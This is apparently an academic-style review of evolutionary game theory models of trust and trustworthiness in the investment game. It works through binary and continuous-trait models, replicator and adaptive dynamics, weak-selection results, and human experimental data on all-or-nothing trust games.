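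Similarly, r alone can't be used to distinguish a trustee who repays trust from one who shares with everybody, because simulated trustees act only after a trustor has sent something. A constant r also can't represent a trustee who wants equal shares, because that trustee's return fraction would have to rise with p. Modellers who give each individual both a p and an r must also decide how the two are related. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report an experiment in which people played both roles. Those who sent at least half their money were no more trustworthy than those who sent less, returning 16% on average as trustees against 18%. But people who returned at least a third as trustees were more trusting than the others, sending $5.33 as trustors against $3.82. A single inherited trait for "cooperativeness" would therefore be a poor summary of both trust and trustworthiness.

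Motives can affect selection directly if other players can detect them, as in Frank's model of honest and dishonest types. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that moral feelings evolved this way. In the trust game, selection would favour a disposition to return money because it makes trustors more likely to send money, even though each return costs the trustee money. If trustors know nothing about the trustee they face, a trustworthy trustee receives no more than a selfish one and keeps less of it.

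## The binary version and why trust disappears in it

In *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020) studied a population in which trustors know nothing about the trustees they meet. They reduced the investment game to two yes-or-no choices and simulated it, first in a well-mixed population and then on several kinds of network. Trust disappeared in the well-mixed population, whatever the size of the investment and the return. Trustworthiness often seemed to survive, which is odd because nothing in the model rewards it.

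### Two choices and two settings

With x for the fixed share of the stake that a trustor can send and r for the fixed share that a trustee can return, the payoffs are as follows, the trustor's first in each cell:

| | Trustee reciprocates | Trustee betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor trusts | 1 − x + brx, b(1 − r)x | 1 − x, bx |
| Trustor does not trust | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Kumar and colleagues used the original multiplier, b = 3. They single out the case x = 1, r = 0.5, where the trustor sends everything and a trustworthy trustee returns half. If the trustee reciprocates, both players get 1.5. If the trustee keeps everything, the trustor gets 0 and the trustee gets 3.

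Chance decides which role an individual plays in each game, so every individual needs a choice for both roles. There are four combinations: trust and reciprocate, trust and betray, don't trust and reciprocate, don't trust and betray. An individual who copies somebody else copies both choices. Game theorists call merging two roles into one population role-based symmetrisation. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) points out that it forces players to be general, with a strategy for either role.

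Kumar and colleagues introduce x and r as measures of trust and trustworthiness, as experimenters do, but in their simulations the modeller sets both numbers before a run starts, and they stay the same for everyone until it ends. Only the yes-or-no choices evolve. If trust dies out at x = 0.8 and r = 0.4, the share of individuals willing to send 80% of their stake has fallen to zero. No trustor in that run could have sent 30% instead, and no trustee could have returned slightly more or less than 40%. Their grid of 20 values of x and 20 of r shows how the outcome depends on the settings, but not which settings a population would arrive at by itself.

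The only quantities that change are f, the share of individuals who invest as trustors, and g, the share who reciprocate as trustees. The claim that "trust evolves" in this model is about f, and it could be true even if everyone sends only 5% of their stake.

They justify the reduction by arguing that, in practice, trustors often just decide whether to trust, and trustees often decide whether to return an amount agreed beforehand. Someone who pays a stranger in advance for a week in a holiday flat is in roughly this situation. But the prior agreement is an addition to the 1995 game, in which the trustee alone decided what a decent return would be, and it makes r more like a price.

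### What an all-or-nothing choice does to people

Reducing the trust game to binary choices would be harmless if people treated the binary game as a coarse version of the full one. *Investment Choice Architecture in Trust Games* (Gómez-Miñambres, Schniter and Shields, 2019) tested this for the trustor's choice. The experimenters gave 134 trustors $10 each. 86 could send any amount, while the other 48 had to send all of it or nothing. In both versions, the experimenters tripled the money sent, and trustees, who started with nothing, could return as much of it as they liked. Each pair played once.

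| | Any amount | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average sent | $5.60 | $7.71 |
| Trustors who sent nothing | 14% | 23% |
| Trustors who sent the full $10 | 24 of 86 | 37 of 48 |
| Average return on $10 | $13.00 | $10.03 |
| Trustees who returned nothing out of $30 | 4% | 19% |
| Trustors' average earnings | $10.18 | $10.02 |
| Trustees' average earnings | $11.03 | $15.40 |

Removing the middle options made trustors send more but earn no more, so all the extra wealth went to the trustees. Trustees returned an average of 43% of the $30 when the trustor could have sent less, but 33% when the only alternative was to send nothing. Trustors needed 33% back to break even, so sending the full amount was profitable on average only when they could also have sent less.

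Gómez-Miñambres and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker signal of trust. A trustor who sends $10 when $7 was possible shows a good deal of trust, but one who had to choose between $10 and nothing might have preferred to send $6, and the trustee cannot tell. In a second experiment, they paid 189 other people for accurate guesses about how trustors with different degrees of trust would behave. Based on those guesses, the probability that a trustor who sent $10 was "completely trusting" was about 97% in the free version. In the all-or-nothing version, it was about 40%, with another 40% for "mostly trusting" and 20% for "somewhat trusting". The guessers also expected a lower return on $10 in the all-or-nothing version, $12.72 compared with $14.44.

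This also bears on the dispute about why trustees return money. A trustee who cares only about the final division should return the same amount in both versions, because in both the trustor has nothing left and the trustee has $30. Any difference in what trustees return must therefore come from how they interpret the trustor's decision. Such a difference is better evidence of reciprocity than a rising return fraction, which a preference for equality can also produce.

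The statistical evidence for the lower return isn't overwhelming. An earlier version of the study, *The Problem with All-or-nothing Trust Games* (Schniter, Sheremeta and Shields, 2015), reported the same results for the all-or-nothing group but had 76 trustors in the free version instead of 86. The average return on $10 in the free version was $12.71, and the difference between versions just missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.053). With the larger sample, p was 0.024. The difference was in the same direction both times, and the second experiment supports the explanation, but the two papers seem to report one set of data at two stages rather than a study and its replication.

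The result means that r depends partly on what the trustor could have done instead, so a modeller can't assume it stays the same across versions of the game. A return fraction of 0.43, taken from the free version, would be too high for a binary model, and the gap matters because it covers the region just above break-even. Reducing the trustee's choice to two options also loses information. Among the 37 trustees who received $30 in the all-or-nothing version, 19% returned nothing, 8% returned less than $10, 24% returned exactly $10 and 49% returned more. A model with a single r has to count the 24% who returned exactly the investment as either trustworthy or not, and neither label fits them very well.

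### Why investment dies out

The collapse of trust is easiest to follow at x = 1 and r = 0.5. Suppose everyone trusts and reciprocates at first. Each individual then earns 1.5 in either role. A newcomer who trusts but betrays earns 1.5 as a trustor and 3 as a trustee, for an average of 2.25. Others copy the newcomer, and betrayal spreads.

Once everybody trusts and betrays, they earn 0 as trustors and 3 as trustees. The average is still 1.5, because betrayal only moves money from one player to the other. A newcomer who neither trusts nor reciprocates keeps 1 as a trustor and still earns 3 as a trustee, for an average of 2. Others copy the newcomer, and the population ends with everybody keeping their stake. They then earn 1 as trustors and 0 as trustees, an average of 0.5, which is a third of what they earned at the start. All of the loss comes from this second step, in which players stop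 investing because betrayal has made it unprofitable.

In a mixed population both steps happen at once, and the replicator dynamics describe how they interact. A trustor who invests earns 1 − x + brxg on average, because a share g of trustees return brx. A trustor who doesn't invest earns 1. The difference is x(brg − 1), so investing pays only when

g > 1/(br)

This is the break-even condition again, with the average return fraction gr in place of r. A trustee who reciprocates gives up brx each time a trustor invests, and trustors invest with frequency f. The two shares therefore change as follows:

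df/dt = f(1 − f) · x(brg − 1)

dg/dt = −g(1 − g) · f · brx

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices*, give the same two equations. The second has only a negative term, so g falls whenever anybody invests. The first can be positive or negative, so investment may grow for a while if g starts high enough. But g keeps falling and eventually drops below 1/(br), after which investment shrinks too. Only trustees have a choice that is always best, and that choice determines the outcome for both roles.

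These equations treat trustors and trustees as two separate populations, whereas each individual in Kumar and colleagues' model has a choice for both roles. Trust and trustworthiness still follow the same course if the four combinations of choices start in equal shares. An individual's payoffs from its two roles add up, as they also do in a related model in *To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (Lim and Masuda, 2024), so investing brings the same advantage or disadvantage whether the individual reciprocates or betrays as a trustee. With equal starting shares, an individual's choice as a trustor is independent of its choice as a trustee, and it stays independent under the replicator dynamics. Both changes happen at half the speed because each individual spends half its time in each role.

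#### A quantity that stays constant

The equations also determine how much trustworthiness is left when investment has gone. Dividing the first by the second removes time, and both x and f cancel from the fraction:

df/dg = −(1 − f)(brg − 1) / (br · g(1 − g))

Collecting the f terms on one side and the g terms on the other, and then integrating, gives a quantity that keeps its starting value throughout:

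(1 − f) · (1 − g)^(1 − 1/(br)) · g^(1/(br)) = constant

Neither this formula nor the numbers below come from the published papers. They are an independent calculation from the two growth equations. If half the trustors invest and half the trustees are trustworthy at the start, the constant is 0.25. Setting f = 0 then gives the value of g at which investment has died out. With b = 3:

| Return fraction r | Share of trustworthy trustees needed for investing to pay | Share left when trust has died out |
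|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | impossible | 0.44 |
| 1/3 | impossible (all would only break even) | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

More generous terms (a higher r) leave fewer trustworthy trustees, for two reasons. A trustee who reciprocates gives up brx, which increases with r. Investors also persist longer when r is higher, because those who meet a trustworthy trustee earn more, and trustworthiness declines for as long as there are investors. At r = 1, the share of investors rises from 50% to about 53% before falling. At r = 0.1, investors lose nearly everything they send and disappear before selection has had much effect on trustees.

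The size of the investment, x, doesn't appear in the formula. It multiplies both equations equally, so cutting x from 1 to 0.1 makes evolution ten times slower but doesn't change the outcome.

However, fewer trustees end up trustworthy when more trustors invest at the start. With r still at 0.5 and half the trustees initially trustworthy, 38% of trustees are trustworthy at the end if 10% of trustors invest at the start. That share falls to 13% if 50% invest at the start and to 1% if 90% do.

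Trustworthiness never disappears completely, however. The left side of the formula has to keep its positive starting value, and it would be zero if g reached zero while some trustors still did not invest. Investment always runs out first. The pressure on trustees is proportional to f, so it weakens as investors become rarer, and whatever trustworthiness is left when they are gone remains.

The same calculation works for human starting values. In the all-or-nothing experiment with students, 37 of 48 trustors invested, and 30 of the 37 trustees who received money returned some of it, about 41% on average. These results give f = 0.77, g = 0.81 and r = 0.41, so investing almost exactly breaks even. Nothing in the model keeps a population at that point, and one that started there and followed the replicator dynamics would lose all its investors and end with about 9% of trustees trustworthy.

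#### A line of resting points

When nobody invests, neither share changes, whatever the value of g. The states without investment therefore form a line of resting points, from no trustworthy trustees to all of them. Part of that line is stable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games*, for a slightly larger game with a multiplier of 3. If 3rg is below 1, the few investors who appear lose money and disappear. If it is above 1, they make a profit and investment spreads.

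Investment doesn't last. Suppose r = 0.5, 99% of trustees are trustworthy and only 1% of trustors invest. By the formula above, investment climbs to about 60% and then falls to zero, while trustworthiness falls throughout and ends at about 10%. A population can leave the line of states with no investment when most trustees are trustworthy, but it returns to that line with few trustworthy trustees left.

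Several variations on the model have the same outcome. *A Synergy of Institutional Incentives and Networked Structures in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Lim and Capraro, 2021) uses payoffs closer to Kreps's game, in which betrayal destroys wealth instead of transferring it, and its well-mixed population also ends as a mixture of the two types that don't invest. Lim and Masuda let several trustors and several trustees interact in a group, and trust failed to evolve in a well-mixed population whether each extra investment added more or less than the one before.

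Zhang and colleagues gave trustors the third option of investing and also paying a small cost γ to reward a trustee who reciprocated. This could make reciprocating more profitable for the trustee. But a trustor who invests without offering the reward always earns γ more than one who offers it, so ordinary investors displace the rewarders. In a well-mixed population, trust then collapses as it does without rewards.

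An outside institution can sustain trust by changing the sign of the trustee's equation. In Lim and Capraro's model, an institution fines trustees who betray an investor. Once the expected fine exceeds the gain from betrayal, which is brx in the notation used here, full trust and trustworthiness become the stable outcome in a well-mixed population. This shows that the trustee's incentive to betray is the main obstacle to trust, since trustors need no incentive of their own if trustees have one.

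### What survives in the simulation

Kumar and colleagues did not use the replicator dynamics for their well-mixed population. They simulated 500 individuals, who started with the four combined strategies at random. At each step the program picked two individuals, and each of them played four games against randomly chosen others, with roles assigned by chance. One of the two then copied the other under the imitation rule given earlier, with 1/K in place of the selection strength β:

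1 / (1 + exp((own payoff − model's payoff)/K))

The "model" is the individual it might copy, and K is the amount of noise, set to 0.1. (The preprint has a misplaced bracket, so K divides the exponential instead of the payoff difference. The form above is the standard one.) Five hundred such steps make one round. The results are averages over 5,000 runs of up to 10,000 rounds each, without mutation.

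Both trusting strategies died out at every combination of x and r. With x = 1 and r = 0.5, this took about 40 rounds and left about 85% of individuals who would not have reciprocated trust and about 15% who would. Kumar and colleagues report that the final share of trustworthy individuals was about 50% when r was very small and fell steadily as r rose, while x had almost no effect. They found much the same pattern on most of the networks they tried.

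The replicator calculation reproduces these results fairly well. It gives a share that starts near 50%, falls as r rises, and does not depend on x. At r = 0.5 it gives 13%, where the simulation gave about 15%. This is a close match for a formula derived under different assumptions, and there are several reasons not to expect an exact one.

The first is the copying rule. Under the replicator dynamics, the speed of change is proportional to the payoff difference. In the simulation, with K = 0.1, an individual who is behind by only 0.5 copies with a probability of 99%, so being behind by 3 barely raises that probability. Lim and Masuda show that this rule becomes the replicator dynamics only when selection is weak. When selection is stronger, the two halves of a package no longer evolve quite independently, and x can matter a little, because a smaller investment shrinks payoff differences relative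 to the noise.

The simulated population is also finite, so its starting shares and the partners each individual meets vary from run to run. Payoffs also depend on the randomly assigned roles, since a trustor who keeps the stake earns 1 and a trustee whom nobody trusts earns 0. So of two individuals with identical strategies, the one who was the trustor more often looks more successful. This luck adds noise to comparisons between strategies without favouring any of them, which makes selection weaker than one would expect from K = 0.1. That may partly explain why the replicator formula does so well.

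The 15% figure is easy to misread because, after the last investor has gone, only neutral drift changes the shares of trustworthy and untrustworthy individuals. Without mutation, drift continues until everyone is the same type. Wang and colleagues note that, in their version of the game, chance decides which type remains, and each type's probability of remaining is its share when investment died out. By a rough calculation, a population of 500 with 15% trustworthy members takes a few hundred rounds on average to become uniform, and these runs lasted up to 10,000 rounds.

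The 15% average probably means that everyone ended up trustworthy in roughly 750 of the 5,000 runs and no one did in the other 4,250, not that 15% of individuals were trustworthy in a typical population. Kumar and colleagues report a similar pattern on square lattices, where most runs ended with a single strategy.

In a well-mixed population, selection can only reduce trustworthiness, and it acts only while there are investors. They write in their summary that trustworthiness evolves "with some probability", which wrongly suggests that something favours it under the right conditions. The 50% who remain trustworthy at a very small r are the same 50% who were there at the start. At larger r, the trustworthiness that remains is what selection had not yet removed when the investors disappeared.

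This trustworthiness is also never tested. The individuals who have it would return money if anyone sent them some, but nobody does, so it costs them nothing and an experimenter watching them play could not tell them apart from the betrayers. In the experiments with people, trustees had real money in their hands and gave some of it up. A simulated population with a 15% share of untested reciprocators explains the fractions those trustees returned no better than a population with none.

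### Noise and one unconditional cooperator

Kumar and colleagues looked briefly at two changes that might sustain trust, both at x = 1 and r = 0.5. One was to raise the noise K from 0.1 to 1, 10 and 100. They interpret noise as poor information about other people's payoffs, or as poor decisions. At K = 10, about 10% of individuals trusted in the long run, and about 1% both trusted and reciprocated.

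Noise on this scale makes copying close to random. An individual who is behind by 3, the largest difference a single game can produce, copies the other with a probability of only 57%, compared with 50% if copying were random. If payoffs had no effect, each of the four strategies would survive equally often, so 50% would trust and 25% would trust and reciprocate. The observed 10% and 1% are far lower, so selection still acted against trust at K = 10, and more strongly against trust combined with reciprocation, but was too weak to eliminate them every time. Most of the surviving trustors also seem to have betrayed others when they played the other role, so this is not the kind of trusting society the model was meant to explain.

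The other change was to add one individual, whom Kumar and colleagues call a good samaritan, who always trusts and always reciprocates. Among the other 499 individuals, a small share kept trusting, whereas none did without the samaritan.

They suggest that such individuals deserve a detailed study, because stubborn cooperators can drive the evolution of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But the result may arise only because the samaritan never stops trusting and the rules of the simulation let others copy it by accident. Someone who doesn't trust has a one in sixteen chance of playing all four games as a trustee, and then earns nothing if nobody invests. A samaritan whom every trustee has betrayed also earns nothing, and when payoffs are equal, the chance of copying is one half. A few new trustors could therefore keep appearing even if each of them does badly and soon switches back.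 To distinguish this from real growth, one would need to know whether the new trustors earn more than their neighbours, or whether having two or ten samaritans instead of one increases the number of new trustors more than proportionally.

A permanent investor also has an effect that works against trust. Without investors, trustworthiness drifts freely and sometimes rises. With one investor always present, f never reaches zero, and every trustee who betrays the samaritan earns 3 instead of the 1.5 an honest trustee would have earned. This puts constant pressure against trustworthiness, though the pressure is slight because any given game has only a small chance of involving the samaritan.

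## Investment and return as continuous evolving traits

Kumar and colleagues set the amounts in advance and let only the yes-or-no choices evolve. Other models, such as those in Tarnita's *Fairness and Trust in Structured Populations* (2015) and Lim's *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020), let the amounts themselves evolve. Each individual has a trait p, the fraction of its stake that it sends as trustor, and a trait r, the fraction of what it receives that it returns as trustee. An individual with p = 0.6 and r = 0.25 sends 60% of its stake as trustor and returns a quarter of what it receives as trustee.

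If chance decides the roles, an individual with (p₁, r₁) who meets one with (p₂, r₂) earns the following, added up over both roles:

1 − p₁ + bp₁r₂ + bp₂(1 − r₁)

The first three terms come from playing trustor and the last from playing trustee. An individual's own p affects only its earnings as trustor, and its own r only its earnings as trustee.

### The same letters with different meanings

Both kinds of model associate r with trustworthiness. In the binary model r is a fixed parameter, like the multiplier, whereas in the continuous model it describes an individual or a population and can change. Wang and colleagues find that trust on a lattice does best when r is slightly above 1/b, which shows what value of r would help trust if it were imposed. Only a model in which r evolves can show whether a population would reach that value on its own.

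Two more models use different notation. *Expectations of Fairness and Trust Co-Evolve in Environments of Partial Information* (Rauwolf and Bryson, 2018) lets the return fraction evolve but represents trust as t, the probability of sending the whole stake. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) uses p for the trustee's probability of cooperating and r for a payoff.

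| Model | What evolves in trustors | What evolves in trustees | What the modeller sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Send x or nothing | Return the share r or nothing | x, r |
| Wang and colleagues | Send x or nothing | Return the share r or nothing | x, r, multiplier u |
| Tarnita; Lim | p, the share sent | r, the share returned | Multiplier b, mutation rate u |
| Rauwolf and Bryson | t, the probability of sending everything | r, the share returned | Multiplier b |
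| McNamara and colleagues | Whether to trust | p, the probability of cooperating | r, each player's payoff if the trustee cooperates |

Some of these differences do not affect average earnings. A trustor who sends everything with probability t earns 1 − t + tbr on average, the same as a trustor who always sends the share t. Trustors also earn this on average if a fraction f = t of them send everything and the rest send nothing. The codings differ mainly in which changes they allow. In a population of non-senders, trust can begin in the binary model only with someone who sends the full x, whereas in the continuous model it can begin with someone who sends 1% of x.

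### Selection by small steps

The simplest way to predict how p and r evolve is to assume that mutations are small and rare. Everyone in the population then has the same p and r until a mutant with slightly different values appears. As Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024) explain in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, the mutant takes over if it earns more against the residents than they earn against one another. Everyone then has the mutant's values until the next mutant appears. This approach, called adaptive dynamics, replaces the sequence of small takeovers with a smooth path along which the population moves in the direction that raises a mutant's payoff fastest. The slope of the mutant's payoff is called the selection gradient.

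Suppose everyone has the values p and r. A mutant that sends p′ earns 1 − p′ + bp′r as trustor, so each extra unit sent changes its payoff by br − 1. A mutant that returns r′ earns bp(1 − r′) as trustee, so each extra unit of r′ changes its payoff by −bp. If mutations are equally frequent and equally large in both traits, then

dp/dt = br − 1

dr/dt = −bp

The two traits stop at 0 and 1 if they get there. (Assigning roles by chance halves both rates and leaves the path the same.)

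These are the replicator equations of the binary game without the factors f(1 − f) and g(1 − g), which approach 0 as a strategy disappears. In the continuous model, mutation keeps supplying variation, so sending can start again from p = 0 if r is above 1/b. Mutation also lets r fall to 0, which g never does in the binary equations.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

dp/dr = −(br − 1)/(bp)

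Multiplying out and dividing by b gives p dp = −(r − 1/b) dr, and integrating both sides gives

p² + (r − 1/b)² = constant

This is the equation of a circle. With p on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical one, the population moves clockwise around the point p = 0, r = 1/b. The circles and the paths that follow come from an independent calculation based on the payoffs, not from a published result. Balabanova and colleagues prove that one component of the dynamics of another game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always has conserved quantities like this one.

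Here are two paths with b = 3, where the centre of the circles is at r = 1/3:

| | Path 1 (p, r) | Path 2 (p, r) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.40 |
| Trust at its highest | 0.53, 0.33 | 0.21, 0.33 |
| Return reaches zero | 0.41, 0 | never |
| End | 0, 0 | 0, 0.12 |

On the first path, trustees initially return half, so sending is profitable and p rises. But r falls from the start, because every trustee gains by returning slightly less. By the time r has dropped to the break-even return of one third, p has grown only from 0.50 to 0.53. After that, p falls too. Trustors are still sending 41% of their stake when returns reach zero, and p then continues to fall to zero.

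The second path follows a smaller circle and reaches p = 0 while r is still about 0.12. Investors then send nothing, so selection on trustees stops and r stays there. Some trustworthiness remains if the circle's radius is smaller than 1/b, which means that p² + r² < 2r/b at the start. As in the binary model, the populations that keep some trustworthiness are those that start with little trust.

Starting from human behaviour makes little difference. The second group in the 1995 experiment, which had seen a report of earlier play, sent 54% and returned 40%. In a population that started at those values, sending would rise by less than half a percentage point before it began to decline.

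The assumption of equal mutation affects the shape of the path more than its end. If p can change ten times as fast as r, the circle becomes an ellipse. From (0.5, 0.5), trust climbs to 0.73 before it collapses, and r ends near 0.10 instead of 0. Trustors who adapt quickly can gain more from good returns while they last, but they also stop trusting sooner, which leaves selection less time to lower r.

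#### What happens after the collapse

A point where the gradient is zero is called a singular point. Modellers check whether nearby populations move towards it, as *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) does for a different game. The only singular point here is the centre of the circles, where there is no sending and r is exactly at break-even. Nearby populations travel around it, without moving closer or further away, until they hit the edge.

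At the edge, r can drift. If it drifts above the break-even value 1/b, sending becomes profitable again and a new half-circle begins, ending with r as far below 1/b as it started above. With b = 3, after a drift to r = 0.5, p peaks at 0.17 and r falls to 0.17. If r starts at 2/3 or higher, it falls all the way to 0. Trust can therefore return from time to time, but each time it does, trustworthiness falls back below break-even.

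How far r can drift depends on how rare trustors are. McNamara and colleagues simulated a related game, closer to Kreps's, in a population where mutation kept producing a few individuals who trusted everyone. Untrustworthy trustees earned more from these individuals, which was enough to make complete untrustworthiness the most common trait. In the idealised equations r stops at 0.12, but it would probably not stay there in a population with steady mutation.

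### Adding chance

The gradient equations are deterministic. Tarnita studied the opposite extreme, a finite population in which chance dominates. Each of the N individuals reproduces at a rate of 1 + β × payoff, where the selection strength β is much smaller than 1/N. Offspring usually inherit their parent's pair (p, r), but occasionally they get a random pair drawn uniformly from the unit square.

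With β at zero, every strategy is equally common on average over a very long time, although at any given moment the population may consist almost entirely of one strategy. A small β makes some strategies slightly more common on average than others. Tarnita calculates which ones with a method that Rand, Tarnita and colleagues had developed in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*. In that game one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can reject the proposal and leave both with nothing.

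If mutation is rare, the population usually contains at most two strategies at once. What matters is then how a strategy S = (p, r) does against each possible rival when half the population uses each. One adds what S earns against itself and against the rival, subtracts what the rival earns against S and against itself, and averages over all rivals. Because rivals are spread evenly over the square, their average p and r are both ½, which gives four averages:

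- S against itself: 1 + (b − 1)p
- S against a random rival: 1 − p + bp/2 + b(1 − r)/2
- a random rival against S: ½ + br/2 + bp/2
- a random rival against its own kind: 1 + (b − 1)/2

The first two minus the last two come to

1 + (b − 2)p − br

If mutation is frequent, many strategies are present together, and a second comparison matters too, namely how much more S earns against a random opponent than an average strategy does. This works out at exactly half the same expression. The mutation rate therefore changes the size of the tilt without changing its sign. A strategy is more common than average if the expression is positive, or

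r < 1/b + (1 − 2/b)p

With b = 3, strategies are more common than average when r < 1/3 + p/3. This means individuals who send nothing are more common than average if they would return less than a third, and those who send everything are if they would return less than two thirds. The next table gives the expression's value for several strategies. To show what these values mean, the last column assumes a β just large enough to make (0, 0) 1% more common than average.

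| Strategy (p, r) | 1 + p − 3r | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| Sends all, returns nothing (1, 0) | 2 | +2% |
| Sends nothing, returns nothing (0, 0) | 1 | +1% |
| Sends all, returns half (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | +0.5% |
| Sends half, returns half (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Sends all, returns all (1, 1) | −1 | −1% |
| Sends nothing, returns all (0, 1) | −2 | −2% |

#### Why full trust with no return comes first

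The expression always falls as r rises, so the most common strategy returns nothing. This strategy is (0, 0), which also sends nothing, when the multiplier b is below 2, and (1, 0), which sends everything, when b is above 2.

The population that follows the circles loses its trust once r is low, but trustors in the weak-selection model meet trustees who return about half on average. Selection in that model is too weak to push the average return down, so random mutation and drift keep it near ½. A trustor who sends one unit gets back b/2 on average, so sending is a good investment if b is above 2, even though trustees always do better by returning nothing.

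The two models are closely related. At the centre of the square, where p and r are both ½, the gradients from the previous calculation are b/2 − 1 for sending and −b/2 for returning. These are half the two coefficients in the weak-selection formula, b − 2 and −b. This link comes from comparing the two results and isn't part of Tarnita's argument. The weak-selection result describes the first step of the path from (0.5, 0.5), on which trust rises and returns fall. Drift keeps bringing the population back to the middle before it can move further along the path.

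Tarnita explains the result by comparing strategies in pairs. The strategy (0, 0) beats every strategy that sends anything, including (1, 0), but (1, 0) beats some strategies by a larger margin. Suppose b = 3 and the rival sends everything and returns everything, with each strategy used by half the population. Adding up the payoffs as before, (0, 0) gets 5 against the rival's 3, a margin of 2, while (1, 0) gets 9 against 3, a margin of 6. Both strategies keep everything the rival sends, but (1, 0) also earns the rival's return as trustor. It has the larger margin whenever the rival returns more than 1/b. Averaged over all rivals, the margins are 1 for (0, 0) and b − 1 for (1, 0), so the second is larger once b exceeds 2.

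The threshold of 2 depends on the assumption about mutants at least as much as on the game. If new strategies returned a share m on average instead of ½, the same calculation would favour sending only if bm were greater than 1. The fraction returned in the first 1995 treatment was 0.30. If mutants returned that share on average, bm would be only 0.9 with tripling, and the most common strategy would be (0, 0). Drawing strategies evenly from the whole range makes trustees considerably more generous on average than the students of 1995, even though it looks neutral.

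### Three meanings of "favoured"

Papers on these models say that selection "favours" a strategy, or that trust "evolves", and they can mean at least three things by it.

Tarnita and Lim both call a strategy "favoured" if it is more common than average. This is a weak requirement, because exactly half the square always meets it in Tarnita's well-mixed model. With b = 3, a strategy that sends everything and returns 60% is in the favoured half, with a value of 0.2. But a strategy that sends everything and returns 50% is more common, and one that sends everything and returns nothing is more common still. Saying that selection favours a return of 60% would be misleading, since it favours lower returns at every level of p. The strategy is above average because it sends a lot, which makes up for what it loses by returning money.

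Rand and colleagues call a strategy "favoured" if it is the most common one. In the well-mixed trust game under weak selection, the most common strategy never returns anything, but it may be only slightly more common than the others. In the example above, (1, 0) is 2% more common than average, and a population observed at a random time would almost certainly be using a different strategy.

Finally, a paper may report the average p and r over a long run. With the same small β, the average p is about 0.501 and the average r about 0.498. At this setting, trustworthiness therefore "evolves" if an average return of one half counts, but not if the criterion is the most common strategy. Averages can also hide what individuals do, since an average p of 0.5 could come from a population that always sends half or from one that sends everything half the time and nothing the rest of the time.

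Lim reports all three for a single population of 100 with b = 3, using a grid of 11 values of p and 11 of r. Mutations are so rare that one mutant takes over or dies out before the next appears. The population therefore moves between 121 uniform states, and the calculation gives the share of time it spends in each. The results for β = 0.05 were as follows:

| Measure | Trust | Return |
|---|---|---|
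| Most common strategy | Low | Zero |
| Average | Middling | Low |
| More common than 1 in 121 | A wide range | Low |

The most common strategy here involves little trust, although the multiplier is well above 2. This doesn't contradict the weak-selection result, which requires β to be much smaller than 1/N. With 100 individuals, 1/N is 0.01, and the β used here is 0.05. Lim also argues that the most common strategy summarizes a flat distribution poorly, and weak selection makes the distribution flat. The peak also moved with the fineness of the grid, while the average hardly changed.

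The average can also mislead, as Rand and colleagues discuss for the ultimatum game. When selection is very weak, offers and demands both average about 0.5 because drift spreads strategies over the whole range. Such an average doesn't rule out that selection always favours selfishness and noise blurs the result. But Rand and colleagues point out that the peak of the distribution also moves to fair strategies when selection is not too strong, which noise alone would not cause.

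In the trust game, the distribution of returns still peaks at r = 0 in both Tarnita's well-mixed model and Lim's single population. The positive average return is therefore a product of drift, not of selection for trustworthiness. The peak for investment does move to full trust, at least when selection is weak and the multiplier is above 2.

In experiments, people send about half and return about a third. A simulation with hardly any selection gives one half for both, and stronger selection lowers the return faster than it lowers sending, so some intermediate selection strength β may well give numbers close to the human ones. Since nobody has measured β for students in a laboratory, we can learn little from such a match about why the students return money.

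### Limits of a single p and a single r

A constant r cannot respond to the amount sent, as the returns of human trustees seem to do. This matters for the direction of selection, because a trustor who sends more may change the return fraction as well. If the return fraction is a function r(p), the payoff from sending slightly more is not br − 1 but

br − 1 + bp × (change in r per unit of p)

Suppose all trustees want equal shares and therefore return the fraction 2/3 − 1/(6p), the formula given earlier for a multiplier of 3. The trustor's payoff is then ½ + p, so each extra unit sent raises the payoff by one unit, and sending would rise until trustors sent everything. A model with a constant r would instead predict that sending declines if trustors start by sending 40%, because the return fraction at that point is 0.25, which is below break-even and gives a gradient of 3 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.25.

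Trustees who equalise would still lose out to trustees who keep more, so trust would still decline in the long run, though in a different way. Selection acts only on replies to amounts that trustors actually send. If everyone sends half, a trustee's reply to a transfer of 90% does not affect the trustee's payoff and can drift, just as all of r drifts when nobody sends. In a model with a full schedule of replies, generous replies could therefore persist at many more untested amounts, and a trustor who sent an unusual amount might receive one.

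The second limitation is that payoffs are linear, so the best p is either 0 or 1 except exactly at break-even. Intermediate amounts can occur while the population is still evolving, or because of noise, but selection never stabilizes investment at a level such as 50%. In the 1995 experiment, however, 25 of the 32 trustors sent some but not all of their money.

With a curved payoff, the best choice could be to send only part of the stake. Suppose the trustee received b√p instead of bp, so that the first dollars sent grew more than later ones. With b = 3, the best amount to send would be 56% of the stake if trustees returned half of what they received, and 20% if they returned 30%. Trustors would then send gradually less as trustees returned less. The amounts sent would be more realistic, but trust would still not last, because trustees who received anything would still gain by returning less.

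The third limitation concerns the strength of selection. Wu, García and colleagues (2013) note in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that it changes only the speed of evolution in an infinitely large population. The circles above are therefore the same for any β. In a finite population, however, the strength of selection can change the ranking of strategies. In one of their examples, a game about contributing to a common pool, individuals who contribute and punish free-riders are the most common type under weak selection, but free-riders overtake them at moderate strength. They also generated games with random payoffs. As selection grew stronger, the ranking changed at least once in about a quarter of the games with three strategies, and a change was almost certain in games with many strategies.

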